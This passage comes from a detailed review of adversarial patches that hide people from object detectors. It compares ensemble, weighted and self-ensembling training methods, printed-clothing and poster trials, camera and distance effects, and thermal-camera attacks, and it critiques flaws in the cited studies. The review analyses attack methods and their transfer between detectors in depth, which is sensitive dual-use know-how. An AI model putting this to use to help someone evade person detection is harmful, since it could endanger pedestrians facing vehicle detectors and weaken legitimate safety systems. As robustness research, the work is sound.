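The TriPatch comparison is also unfair to UPC. It tests one UPC pattern on every detector, whereas its NatPatch figures match the white-box results of Hu and colleagues on all five detectors that the two studies share. It therefore compares a transferred UPC pattern with patterns made for each target detector.

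In a third, more damaging test, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *DOEPatch* that UPC was at most 2.4 points stronger than random noise on each of five detectors, including two versions of Faster R-CNN. They attribute this to differences in the training images, and the smaller covered area probably matters too. In the original simulation, the two surrogates recognized the walking person in 4% and 6% of images with eight patterns, and in 26% and 48% with three.

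### Adding up the losses of several detectors

Wu and colleagues turn their objective into an ensemble objective by summing it over detectors:

$$L_{\text{ens}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_{j} \sum_{i} \max\{S_i^{(j)}(R_\theta(I, P)) + 1,\ 0\}^2$$

The new index j runs over the detectors, and S_i^(j) is the score that detector j gives to its candidate box i. As before, P is the pattern, I is a training image, and R is the function that pastes the pattern onto the image.

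The summed loss can be low even if some detectors still find the person. Suppose two detectors each contribute a loss of 10. A pattern that cuts the first to 1 and leaves the second at 10 has a total of 11, which is lower than the 12 from a pattern that cuts both to 6. The optimization moves in whatever direction lowers the total fastest, so most of the early reduction can come from a detector that is easy to fool. A detector with more candidate boxes or larger scores can also dominate because it contributes more to the sum.

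The formula has a partial safeguard. Once all of a detector's boxes score −1 or lower, that detector adds nothing, and only the other detectors guide further changes to the pattern. By then, however, the pattern may be so specialized to that detector that it is hard to improve against the others.

Wu and colleagues made three ensemble patterns and tested them on their two YOLO and two Faster R-CNN models and on retrained copies. The table shows AP for people on five of these eight detectors.

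| Pattern made on | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 25.7 |
| R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv2 and R50-FPN | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and retrained R50-FPN | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 | 33.6 |

Each ensemble pattern lowered AP more on all eight victim detectors than the pattern made on its Faster R-CNN member alone. None matched the pattern made on YOLOv2 alone, which left an average of 18.1 AP across the eight detectors, while the ensemble patterns left between 21.2 and 23.7. The three-detector ensemble pattern was less effective than the YOLOv2 pattern even on YOLOv3, leaving 29.8 AP compared with 18.1, although YOLOv3 was part of the ensemble and was not used to make the YOLOv2 pattern.

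The ensembles are worse than the YOLOv2 pattern but not worse than the YOLOv3 pattern, which averages 25.7, although Wu and colleagues write that the ensembles are worse than the YOLO patterns in general.

Of the eight victims, YOLOv3 is the most distant from the ensemble of YOLOv2 and R50-FPN. Adding YOLOv2 to R50-FPN lowers YOLOv3's score only from 40.2 to 39.0, even though a pattern trained on YOLOv2 alone lowers it to 18.1. R50-FPN, the Faster R-CNN member, seems to have had more influence on the optimization. This may be because it proposes boxes at several resolutions and so contributes many more boxes to the sum being optimized, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

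The ensemble patterns were also the most effective on photographs from two other collections. The detectors attacked in that test were R50-C4 and R50-FPN, and every ensemble contained a version of R50-FPN. The result is evidence that the patterns transfer to new images and new training data, but it doesn't show whether they transfer to an unfamiliar type of detector.

An ensemble made up only of YOLO models can also be unbalanced. Hu and colleagues optimized one pattern on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny, a small version of YOLOv4. It lowers YOLOv4-tiny to 18.51 mAP but YOLOv2 only to 49.42, while a pattern made on YOLOv2 alone lowers YOLOv2 to 12.06. Patterns made on four detectors other than YOLOv2 also lowered YOLOv2's mAP more than the ensemble pattern did. This may be partly because the method accepts only pictures that an image generator can produce, such as dogs, which may make it hard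 to find a pattern that works against all three detectors.

### Shifting weight to the stubborn detector

DOEPatch tries to prevent one detector from dominating by adjusting each detector's weight during optimization. For K detectors with losses L_1 to L_K, it solves

$$\min_{P}\ \max_{w}\ \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L_i(P) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \left\| w - \frac{1}{K} \right\|^2 \right]$$

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The optimization alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, it changes the pattern to lower the weighted loss. With the pattern fixed, it moves weight towards the detectors that still have a high loss, so the next change to the pattern concentrates on them. The last term penalizes unequal weights. If γ is zero, all the weight can go to the detector that currently resists best, and if γ is very large, the method becomes a plain average.

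Tan and colleagues compared fixed and adjusted weights for an ensemble of YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone. The table gives the AP for people. Without a pattern, YOLOv3 scores 87.00 and Faster R-CNN scores 91.04.

| Pattern | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Made on Faster R-CNN alone | 80.28 | 50.97 |
| Made on YOLOv3 alone | 32.89 | 85.70 |
| Ensemble, equal weights | 82.66 | 50.29 |
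| Ensemble, nearly all weight on YOLOv3 | 40.25 | 76.45 |
| Ensemble, adjusted weights | 45.09 | 47.10 |

With equal weights, the ensemble produces a pattern that works almost entirely on Faster R-CNN and barely affects YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN is the harder of the two to fool, since a white-box pattern lowers its AP by 40 points and YOLOv3's by 54, so its dominance more likely comes from the scale of the two losses. Of the weightings tried, only the adjusted one brought both detectors below 50 AP. Adjusting the weights helped less for the more similar pair of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, lowering YOLOv2 from 15.62 to 13.19 AP and YOLOv3 from 36.27 to 29.20.

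These figures all concern members of the ensemble. Two detectors were outside every ensemble in the study, YOLOv4 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Pattern made on | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No detector (random noise) | 91.67 | 83.37 |
| YOLOv2 | 49.49 | 73.83 |
| YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 44.05 | 71.98 |
| YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 74.23 | 73.48 |
| All three | 70.85 | 74.95 |

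Adding YOLOv3 to YOLOv2 in the training ensemble improves the attack on YOLOv4 by about 5 points and on a Faster R-CNN outside the ensemble by less than 2. Adding a Faster R-CNN as well weakens the attack on YOLOv4 by 27 points and does not help even against the other Faster R-CNN. A more varied ensemble does not necessarily transfer better. The pattern has limited space, so features that defeat one member may displace features that would have worked on an outside detector.

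Tan and colleagues compare their patterns with the one by Thys and colleagues, which leaves YOLOv4 at 65.46 AP. Tan's pattern trained on two YOLO detectors together leaves AP 21 points lower. But Tan's pattern trained on YOLOv2 alone already leaves it 16 points lower, so about three quarters of the advantage comes from changes other than training on two detectors.

Tan and colleagues tested newer detectors. They trained a new pattern on the small YOLOv5 model and tested it on other sizes of YOLOv5 and on two YOLOv7 models. The pattern lowered mAP from 95.7 to 65.1 on YOLOv7 and from 95.2 to 59.4 on the larger YOLOv7. They name only one training detector, so the pattern was apparently not trained on an ensemble. The test also has no noise or blank control, and all the detectors tested belong to the YOLO family.

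The ensemble patterns may also be useful for defence. Tan and colleagues added images of them to the training data of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Retraining Faster R-CNN with the pattern made on two YOLO detectors raised its AP against a pattern made on Faster R-CNN only from 48.92 to 58.47. Retraining it with the pattern made on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN raised the score to 80.82, so the benefit depended on which detectors the training pattern was made on. Tan and colleagues did not test new patterns optimized against the retrained detectors.

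### Averaging five YOLO models

*MVPatch* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) averages the scores of a larger ensemble of five YOLO models, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv4-tiny. It adds a term that penalizes differences between the pattern and a chosen picture, so that the pattern looks like an ordinary image.

They justify the averaging with two mathematical results. One is that, if the loss function is convex, the loss of an averaged model is never higher than the average loss of its members. This result concerns the averaged model's accuracy and does not show that a pattern which fools the averaged model will also fool a detector that was not part of the average.

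The other result says that averaging makes the combined score more stable. Suppose each of M detectors has a score with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}\big(1 + (M-1)\rho\big)$$

Zhou and colleagues write 2ρ where the formula should have (M − 1)ρ, and the two are equal only for three detectors. Their variance therefore falls towards zero as the ensemble grows, however similar its members are, whereas the correct variance never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.8, averaging five detectors reduces the variance by 16%, not the 48% their formula gives. So even by this argument, adding more variants of the same detector soon stops helping.

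They also used the same method to make a pattern on each ensemble member alone, so their experiments isolate the effect of the ensemble better than most. The table shows mAP on the three detectors outside the ensemble, with the clean score set to 100.

| Pattern | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | 81.86 | 61.75 | 72.05 |
| The chosen picture, unaltered | 75.07 | 60.66 | 66.76 |
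| Best pattern from a single member | 45.11 | 47.32 | 56.91 |
| Ensemble of five | 35.72 | 42.07 | 54.57 |
| Ensemble of five, without the natural-look term | 34.35 | 34.95 | 48.95 |

The ensemble improves on the best single-member pattern by 9.4 points on YOLOv5, 5.3 on Faster R-CNN and 2.3 on SSD. The gain is largest on YOLOv5, the only outside detector from the same family as the members. Unlike the ensembles of Wu and colleagues, this one also does well on its own members. On four of the five, it beats the pattern made for that detector alone.

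Zhou and colleagues also tried minimizing the highest score among the five detectors instead of the average. This method resembles DOEPatch without its penalty on unequal weights. It worked less well than minimizing the average on all eight detectors, and left Faster R-CNN at 49.40 instead of 42.07. Always attacking the most resistant detector therefore also seems to be a poor strategy. The reported mean for this variant does not match the individual scores, two of which are identical, so at least one entry is probably a misprint.

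The MVPatch paper's headline "black box" score overstates transfer. It averages the drop relative to grey and random-noise patches, and MVPatch without the natural-look term scores 64.47, compared with 46.29 for the pattern of Thys and colleagues. These values can be reproduced closely only by including all eight detectors, five of which MVPatch was trained on. On the other three, the average drop relative to grey is 44.5% for MVPatch and 34.0% for the older pattern, so the lead shrinks from 18 points to about 10. On SSD, AdvTexture scores 36.12, better than MVPatch, although it was made on YOLOv2 alone.

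Ensembles that contain only YOLO models can be compared by their effect on Faster R-CNN. In MVPatch, the ensemble lowers Faster R-CNN's score by 5.3 points more than the study's best single-member pattern does. In DOEPatch, the ensemble's advantage is 0.2 points on one version of Faster R-CNN and 1.9 on the other. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the ensemble does 8.7 points worse than the best single-member pattern and about the same as a grey patch. All of these patterns were tested on colour images. None of the ensemble studies tested a transformer detector, so they don't show whether adding more YOLO models helps against one.

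### Self-ensembling

An attacker may have only one suitable detector. *T-SEA*, the 2022 study whose control patches appear earlier, treats this as a problem of too little training data. The T-SEA team start from a standard result in learning theory. With probability 1 − σ,

$$\text{error on new cases} \leq \text{error on training cases} + \sqrt{\frac{\log c + \log(1/\sigma)}{N}}$$

N is the number of training cases, each an image paired with a detector, and c measures how complicated the pattern can be. More images, more detectors or a simpler pattern should therefore narrow the gap between the surrogate and unknown victim detectors.

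T-SEA imitates all three with random changes during optimization:

- **The images.** Small changes in framing, colour and rotation produce more varied training photographs.
- **The detector.** Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction F(z) to their input z. T-SEA randomly rescales this correction, so the block outputs z + sF(z), where s is sometimes 1 and sometimes a random number. Each pass therefore uses a slightly different network.
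- **The pattern.** T-SEA blanks out a random square of the pattern, much as DePatch later did with random blocks.

The bound motivates the method but does not guarantee transfer, because it assumes the training cases are independent samples from the same population as the new cases. Disturbed copies of one YOLO model share its architecture, training data and most of its learned features, so they are a poor sample of detectors in general.

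The team also revised the basic training procedure and reported the revision's effect separately for patterns made on YOLOv2. The table shows mAP on the seven other detectors, five of which are YOLO models.

| Pattern made on YOLOv2 | Mean of all seven | Mean of five YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | 74.95 | 78.18 | 61.75 | 72.05 |
| Thys and colleagues | 36.46 | 34.93 | 39.27 | 41.28 |
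| Revised basic training | 16.59 | 12.51 | 29.73 | 23.82 |
| Revised training and self-ensembling | 9.16 | 5.45 | 16.38 | 20.55 |

Most of the 27.3-point drop in the mean from the older method to T-SEA comes from the revised basic training, which alone accounts for 19.9 points, rather than from self-ensembling. Faster R-CNN is an exception, with 13.4 points from self-ensembling and 9.5 from the revised training. This larger benefit from self-ensembling does not extend to all less closely related detectors, since on SSD it contributes 3.3 points and the revised training 17.5.

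T-SEA's headline mean of 9.16 is its best result among the eight surrogates and is not typical. Its means for the other surrogates go as high as 47.93, and the average over all eight is about 25.5. T-SEA still transfers considerably better than the older method, which averages 46.8.

In another experiment with YOLOv5 as the surrogate, the team changed only the optimization algorithm. The older method's mean on the other detectors ranged from 32.93 to 55.97, while T-SEA's stayed between 15.43 and 19.59. A new method can thus gain more than 20 points over a poorly optimized older attack without any new idea about transfer.

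A table meant to separate the three kinds of random change appears to contain an error. Its starting row, labelled "E-baseline" for the revised basic training, gives 13.39 mAP on YOLOv5 and a mean of 48.25 on the other detectors, but other tables in the paper report the same figures for the older method. Either the row has the wrong label or someone copied the wrong numbers.

From that row, the mean falls to 42.42 with varied images, 39.40 with a varied detector and 32.54 with a partly hidden pattern. With all three changes, it falls to 19.59. Assuming the three changes share a starting point, hiding part of the pattern was the most effective. But if the true mean for revised training was much lower than 48.25, the individual changes contributed less than they appear to, and some may have weakened the attack. The table is not enough to determine how much of the improvement on YOLOv5 is due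 to self-ensembling.

The comparison with MVPatch raises doubts about the need to build a pattern on several detectors. T-SEA's pattern, made on YOLOv2 alone, leaves YOLOv5 at 6.91, Faster R-CNN at 16.38 and SSD at 20.55. MVPatch uses five detectors and leaves them at 34.35, 34.95 and 48.95, even without the term that makes its pattern look natural. Zhou and colleagues cite T-SEA as an inspiration but did not include it in their comparison, so these scores come from separate studies. Both studies report the same grey-patch scores for all eight detectors, which suggests that they used the same test set-up. Their scores for the pattern of Thys and colleagues differ by up to about 7 points on these three detectors, far less than the gap between T-SEA and MVPatch.

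T-SEA's patterns generalize less well to new images than its main results suggest. T-SEA optimized them on INRIA Person photographs, then tested the YOLOv5 pattern on people from COCO and on surveillance footage.

| Test images | On YOLOv5, the surrogate | Mean on the other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA Person | 1.37 | 19.59 |
| COCO | 37.28 | 38.87 |
| Surveillance footage | 38.71 | 19.91 |

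On COCO, the mean for the other detectors is 38.87, twice as high as on INRIA Person, and the pattern has lost almost all of its advantage on its own surrogate. On the surveillance footage, it is more effective against the other detectors than against YOLOv5. Neither dataset has a blank control, so an unknown part of the remaining effect is occlusion. The pattern of Thys and colleagues leaves means of 52.54 on COCO and 34.08 on the surveillance footage, so T-SEA's means are about 14 points lower on both.

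All eight detectors in the T-SEA study date from 2020 or earlier, and none is a transformer. T-SEA's good results do not carry over to newer YOLO versions, as the *AdvSerial* tests on nano models showed.

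## What survives printing, clothing and real cameras

In nearly all the transfer tests so far, software pasted the pattern into a finished image. A pattern worn by a real person passes through a printer, a lens, a sensor and image compression before a detector processes it, and each step can weaken it. This loss occurs even if the detector is the same one used as the surrogate. If the detector is different, imperfect transfer weakens the pattern further.

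Detectors report a person only when their confidence passes a threshold, so a pattern that survives either printing or transfer to another detector can still fail when it faces both. Suppose two detectors normally give a person a confidence of 0.9 and report anything above 0.5. A digitally pasted pattern lowers the score to 0.1 on its surrogate and to 0.4 on the other detector, so both miss the person. If printing and photography then raise each score by 0.2, the surrogate still misses the person at 0.3, but the other detector finds them at 0.6.

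To separate the effect of changing detectors from the effect of moving to the physical world, researchers need to test a pattern on both its surrogate and another detector, digitally and in front of a camera, but few do. *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) reports a success rate of up to 82.28% in digital tests on YOLOv7 and 65% in physical tests on YOLOv3-tiny running in smart cameras. Both the detector and the setting changed, so the 17-point difference can't be attributed to either alone. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses "transferability" for both success on unseen detectors and success after printing, although a pattern can have one without the other.

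### Posters, shirts and paper dolls

Wu and colleagues came closest to measuring both losses. They printed ten patterns as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. The full set of 630 photographs also included people without a poster. Seven patterns were optimized, and three were controls: a white sheet, the Seurat painting and the best pattern held upside down.

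The optimized posters hurt detection more than the controls did, and patterns that worked well digitally tended to work well on paper. But the patterns were weaker on paper, and the loss was very uneven. The posters only slightly degraded R50-FPN, a Faster R-CNN model and the most robust detector. In the digital test, the YOLOv2 pattern had lowered the same model's AP far more than a grey patch did, so much of that strong transfer was lost in the physical test. Wu and colleagues show the physical scores only in charts and used different images for the two tests, so the exact loss is unknown.

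FCOS, an anchor-free detector, was the most vulnerable. The YOLOv2 poster fooled it even though none of the patterns was trained against an anchor-free detector. Wu and colleagues suggest that FCOS relies on the centre of the body, which a poster covers. But control posters covering the same area did not fool it, so the printed content must have mattered too. The FCOS model in their digital tests was built on R50-FPN, so sharing a backbone evidently does not make two detectors react alike to a poster.

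The clothing test reversed the result for FCOS. Wu and colleagues took 360 photographs of a person in eight printed designs at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances, including some without adversarial clothing. Sweatshirts with YOLOv2 patterns evaded YOLOv2 about 50% of the time but did not transfer well to other detectors. FCOS was quite robust, possibly because printed shirts resemble the clothing in its training images more than a poster does. An operator can't infer from a poster test how a detector will perform against adversarial clothing.

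The clothing test had no sweatshirt with an unoptimized print as a control, so it does not show how much of the 50% an ordinary busy pattern would achieve. Simulating crumpled fabric during optimization did not improve transfer and made the pattern weaker, probably because the optimization became harder.

To find out why the patterns work less well physically than digitally, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls". They printed 20 COCO photographs, laid separately printed patterns on the people in them, and photographed the result. The small prints were faithful copies of the digital patterns, but they fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the large posters did. They concluded that most of the gap between digital and physical attacks comes from the imaging process, which includes the camera's own processing, the limited number of pixels, and compression.

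The experiment makes large-format printing an unlikely cause. But Wu and colleagues had also proposed that the artificial border of a pasted patch helps digital attacks. A paper doll lacks that border too, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of losing it from damage done by the camera. They report the doll results only for YOLOv2, the surrogate for most of the patterns, so it's unclear whether a camera weakens transferred patterns more than white-box ones.

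### An elevated surveillance camera

Huang and colleagues tested their AdvSerial clothing with a surveillance camera mounted 3 m high indoors and 5 m high outdoors. Their main physical result is a 74.8% success rate against YOLOv5n, which gave the person in the printed clothing a confidence below 0.5 in 392 of 525 images. Average confidence fell from 84.30% with ordinary clothing to 39.38%.

YOLOv5n was also the surrogate, so this is a white-box result. The same method averaged 89.85% on YOLOv5n in digital tests, roughly 15 points higher than in the physical test, if the two sets of images are comparable. Digital transfer from YOLO models to Faster R-CNN reached at most 29.90% in the same study, so a similar drop in physical tests could remove half of the effect or more.

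Huang and colleagues also filmed ten videos, half of them indoors, of people moving in different ways. They again made the AdvSerial pattern using YOLOv5n. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the detector found the person.

| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NatPatch | 75.42 | 79.18 | 88.65 | 85.34 | 82.51 | 72.86 |
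| AdvTexture | 8.42 | 21.67 | 61.34 | 53.28 | 48.93 | 16.75 |
| AdvReal | 14.36 | 23.41 | 52.18 | 57.35 | 41.76 | 12.48 |
| AdvSerial | 8.73 | 17.58 | 29.27 | 35.63 | 15.82 | 7.54 |

A person wearing the AdvSerial print is four times as detectable when walking as when standing still, and walking is probably the most common case for a street camera. Huang and colleagues attribute this to moving limbs, which hide parts of the print and expose more of the body's natural shape.

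The rows for the older patterns could be the most informative about transfer, but Huang and colleagues name neither the surrogate for those patterns nor the victim in the physical test. In their digital comparison, they used the released versions, which were made on YOLOv2. If they printed the same versions and tested them on YOLOv5n, AdvTexture transferred remarkably well, hiding a standing person more than 90% of the time. That would be hard to reconcile with the digital tests, in which AdvTexture barely affected YOLOv5 and was only moderately successful on YOLOv2 itself.

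In the distance test, which covered more detectors, a person walked outdoors from 5 m to 30 m away from the camera. In good light, the AdvSerial clothing mostly kept the confidence of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 below 0.5, and YOLOv5 detected the person only sporadically. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR were more reliable at close range but got worse at medium and long range. In poor light, the detectors' reliable range fell by 2 to 5 m even with ordinary clothing, and by more with the pattern.

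Huang and colleagues plot these results without giving success rates and do not say which detector was the surrogate. The failures on Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR may therefore be white-box results. In their discussion, they also claim high effectiveness at up to 40 m, although the physical test ended at 30 m.

Success depended heavily on viewing direction. In the physical test at 3 m, the success rate on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 was high from most sides but close to zero from some directions behind the person. On YOLOv5 it exceeded 80% from the front and sides and was lower from some rear angles. In simulation, the pattern had kept a success rate of at least 95% throughout the rear half of the tested range. The two results are not directly comparable, because the simulation varied the vertical viewing angle and the physical test varied the horizontal one, but the near-total failures from behind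 are still a reason not to rely on the simulated figure.

None of these physical tests includes a detector newer than YOLOv5. The AdvSerial results on YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 are all digital.

### Trials at close range

Yan and colleagues tested their TriPatch pattern under much easier conditions. A volunteer wearing the printed patch stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 m from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. The team ran 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. The patch worked better at 1 and 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, and best when the volunteer faced the camera.

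They describe 1.5 m as representative of far-range surveillance, but the nearest position in the AdvSerial distance test was more than three times as far away. With the same camera, a patch at 15 m would cover about a hundredth of the pixels it covers at 1.5 m. Twenty trials also give only a rough estimate. If 16 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%, even if the trials are independent.

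A more basic problem is that Yan and colleagues do not name the detector in the physical trials, so they may have tested the patch on the same detector they used to train it. They also compare people wearing the patch only with people wearing no patch, so some of the successes could come from the patch covering part of the body, particularly at such short distances. The trials therefore add no support for the strong digital transfer the paper reports.

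Cao and colleagues ran a small driving test with a better control. A car approached a standing person at about 7 km/h, starting from 20 m away, while a phone inside recorded video. When the person held blank paper, YOLOv4-tiny detected them with a confidence above 0.9. When the person held the team's own P³A pattern, it failed to detect them for 2.3 continuous seconds. Three older patterns hid the person for between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds.

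The long gap occurred in roughly the last 4 m before the car reached the person, when a sheet of paper fills a large part of the picture. This is alarming for a vehicle but is weak evidence about a camera on a building. Cao and colleagues do not name the surrogate for this test either, and they acknowledge that they could not keep the background, light and position exactly the same between recordings.

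### Small people in large frames

Distance matters because a detector needs enough pixels to register the pattern. The surveillance camera in the AdvSerial tests records frames 1,920 pixels wide. Through its wide-angle lens, a print half a metre across spans roughly 100 pixels at 5 m and 17 at 30 m. If software shrinks the frame to a width of 416 pixels, the input size Huang and colleagues used for optimization, the print spans only about 22 and 4 pixels at those distances, and most of the pattern's fine structure is lost.

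A sharper camera does not necessarily help the attacker, because high-resolution footage often shows a wider scene with smaller people. Cao and colleagues examined this digitally. Researchers usually optimize patterns on pictures of around 600 pixels, such as those in INRIA Person, but the images in this study's seven driving collections are 1,233 to 1,920 pixels wide. The table shows the study's stricter success rate, PASR, which requires that no box overlap the person, averaged over the driving collections and COCO. All the optimized patterns use YOLOv2 as their surrogate.

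| Pattern | on YOLOv2 | on YOLOv4 | on YOLOv5 | on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.42 | 18.22 | 22.14 | 23.07 |
| Thys and colleagues | 21.86 | 19.47 | 25.19 | 31.56 |
| T-SEA | 67.18 | 23.16 | 31.67 | 26.03 |
| P³A | 71.28 | 31.20 | 35.74 | 47.46 |

The pattern of Thys and colleagues barely beats noise even on YOLOv2, its own surrogate. The detector's mAP is 76.33 with the pattern and 81.74 with noise, a gap of about 5 points. On INRIA Person, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) measured a gap of 67 points between the same pattern and noise on YOLOv2, in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. The two studies may have used different patch sizes, but a change of images can remove most of a pattern's effect even without printing it or switching detectors.

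T-SEA remains strong on YOLOv2 but transfers poorly by this criterion. On Faster R-CNN, it makes people vanish in only 3% more of the images than noise does. Its effect looks much larger in mAP, which is 53.39 with T-SEA and 82.50 with noise. The pattern evidently disturbs the boxes of many people whom Faster R-CNN still partly detects.

P³A was designed for people who fill less of the frame, and it transfers better than T-SEA. Its PASR on unseen detectors, averaged over eight surrogates and the driving collections, is 54.7%, compared with 46.1% for T-SEA. P³A also uses a different objective, so the comparison does not isolate how much of the gain comes from handling small figures. It also does not measure how much of the gain would remain with a real camera.

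Physical tests give conflicting results on the effect of distance. Bagley and colleagues found that their patterns generally weakened between 2 and 9 m, with erratic exceptions, while the AdvSerial clothing was more effective against Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR at longer distances. The clothing covers much more of the body, which may explain part of the difference. Another reason is that distant people are harder to detect even without an adversarial pattern, as Bagley and colleagues saw with a blank screen and with noise, so a weak pattern can push an already low score below the threshold. Without a control at every distance, this can be mistaken for a stronger attack.

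### Light and camera processing

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) measured how far digital simulations of light and colour differ from real conditions. They placed a printed patch in a room with a few household objects and a picture of a person, changed the conditions one at a time, and then made the same changes digitally. Their main patch, made on YOLOv3, differs from a person-hiding pattern because it was meant to suppress all detections in the scene from beside the objects.

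Brightening the room with the camera's exposure time fixed overexposed parts of the image, and YOLOv3 then detected the objects as well as it did without a patch. The patch still worked when the image was brightened digitally. An overexposed sensor loses the pattern's detail because it records many different shades as the same white, whereas digitally brightening a correctly exposed image can preserve that detail.

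Coloured light produced another mismatch between simulation and reality. In one example, the detector reached an mAP of 0.40 under a real coloured lamp but only 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the simulation made the patch look much stronger than it was. This happened even though Schack and colleagues had trained a small neural network to find the digital changes that best matched the photographs. Tilting the patch had similar effects in the real and digital tests. The team repeated the brightness and colour tests with a second camera, but used only one indoor scene and did not test the patch on a second detector.

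A camera's processor also alters an image after capture by adjusting colour, contrast and noise. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier person-hiding attacks overlooked this step. They optimized a pattern against a simulated camera while changing the camera's settings to weaken the pattern. They report that it hid people in images from two cameras and four smartphones, and they compare it with T-SEA on all six devices in a controlled scene.

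A pattern that works with six cameras may still fool only one detector, but working across cameras seems compatible with transferring between detectors. Cao and colleagues included a version made on YOLOv5 in their digital comparison. Its PASR was 18 points higher than that of noise on YOLOv5 and 15 points higher on Faster R-CNN, so most of this modest effect transferred. The comparison used no new photographs, so it doesn't show whether the pattern would still work if both the camera and the detector changed.

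### Missing controls and unreported failures

In the first person-hiding study, Thys and colleagues filmed people with their printed patch and reported that it worked well, but gave no physical success rate. Later studies followed this example, and Bagley and colleagues criticize the field for relying on such demonstrations or on success rates from videos in which pose, position and light differ between patterns.

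Their own protocol removes most of these differences. They placed a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory and showed one pattern after another in the same position, along with a black screen and random noise as controls. They varied the distance, the horizontal angle by up to 45 degrees each way and the vertical angle by up to 20. A screen emits light and cannot crease, so the results do not carry over directly to paper or cloth. In a further test with real people, the patterns failed in most of the poses that involved turning or moving sideways.

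The table compares the physical tests in six studies of person-hiding patterns.

| Physical test | Detector tested | Surrogate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, filmed patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv2 | No pattern |
| Wu and colleagues, posters | Several, including FCOS | YOLOv2 or several detectors | White sheet, painting, upside-down pattern |
| Huang and colleagues, 525 images | YOLOv5n | YOLOv5n | Ordinary clothing |
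| Huang and colleagues, distance | Five detectors | Not stated | Ordinary clothing |
| Yan and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | No pattern |
| Cao and colleagues | YOLOv4-tiny | Not stated | Blank paper |
| Bagley and colleagues | YOLOv2 | YOLOv2 | Black screen, random noise |

Of the six studies, only the one by Wu and colleagues both reports results from physical tests on detectors known to differ from the surrogate and includes control patterns. The detectors it used date from 2019 or earlier.

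Bagley and colleagues ran physical transfer tests but left out the figures because the results were "not good enough to be reported". In digital tests, the same patterns had transferred well to the two smallest YOLOv5 models and moderately to DETR. The researchers attribute the poor physical results to the additional degradation between the digital and the physical world. If other teams also leave out failed physical transfer tests, the published results overstate how well these patterns work against an unknown detector.

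## Thermal cameras and paired visible-thermal systems

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, so it works in complete darkness. Its image has a single channel, in which a brighter pixel normally means a warmer surface. Two inks on the same shirt usually have about the same temperature, so a colour print that stands out in a photograph is usually missing from the thermal image.

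Transferring a pattern from visible-light to thermal detectors is a different problem from transferring it between architectures. When a pattern made on YOLOv2 fails against Faster R-CNN, it is still present in the second detector's input but has less effect on the output. The pattern never appears in a thermal camera's image, and adding more visible-light detectors to the optimization cannot make it appear. An attacker instead needs areas that differ in apparent temperature, which is the temperature a surface seems to have in the thermal image.

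Sunlight creates a partial exception. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, found that printed colours heat up by different amounts in the sun, and they describe the effect with a simple heat balance:

$$\varepsilon \sigma \left(T_s^4 - T_a^4\right) = \alpha G$$

Here T_s is the temperature of the surface, T_a is the temperature of its surroundings, α is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, ε is how readily the surface emits heat, and σ is a physical constant. Colours that absorb different shares of sunlight reach different temperatures, so a sunlit print can show up in a thermal image. At night G is zero and the formula gives every colour the temperature of its surroundings, so the effect disappears when thermal cameras are most useful. Long and colleagues also tested the effect on vehicles, which lack the body heat that warms a person's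 clothing from inside.

Heat patterns have to be coarser than printed ones. Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, point out that thermal images contain little texture and that fine temperature detail is hard to produce on a surface. They simulated several patches on a YOLOv5 detector fine-tuned on thermal images, which scored 92.0 AP without a patch. Random noise lowered the score to 64.4, and a coarse pattern that someone could physically produce lowered it to 36.2. A finely textured pattern made with the method of Thys and colleagues, which can exist only in software, lowered it to 20.7. Thermal detectors are thus no more resistant in principle, but attackers cannot physically produce some of the strongest patterns.

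### The first thermal garments

*Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) presented the first physical attack on a thermal person detector, using a flat board that worked mainly from the front. Xiaopei Zhu also led three of the later studies discussed here, so much of the evidence on thermal transfer comes from one research group.

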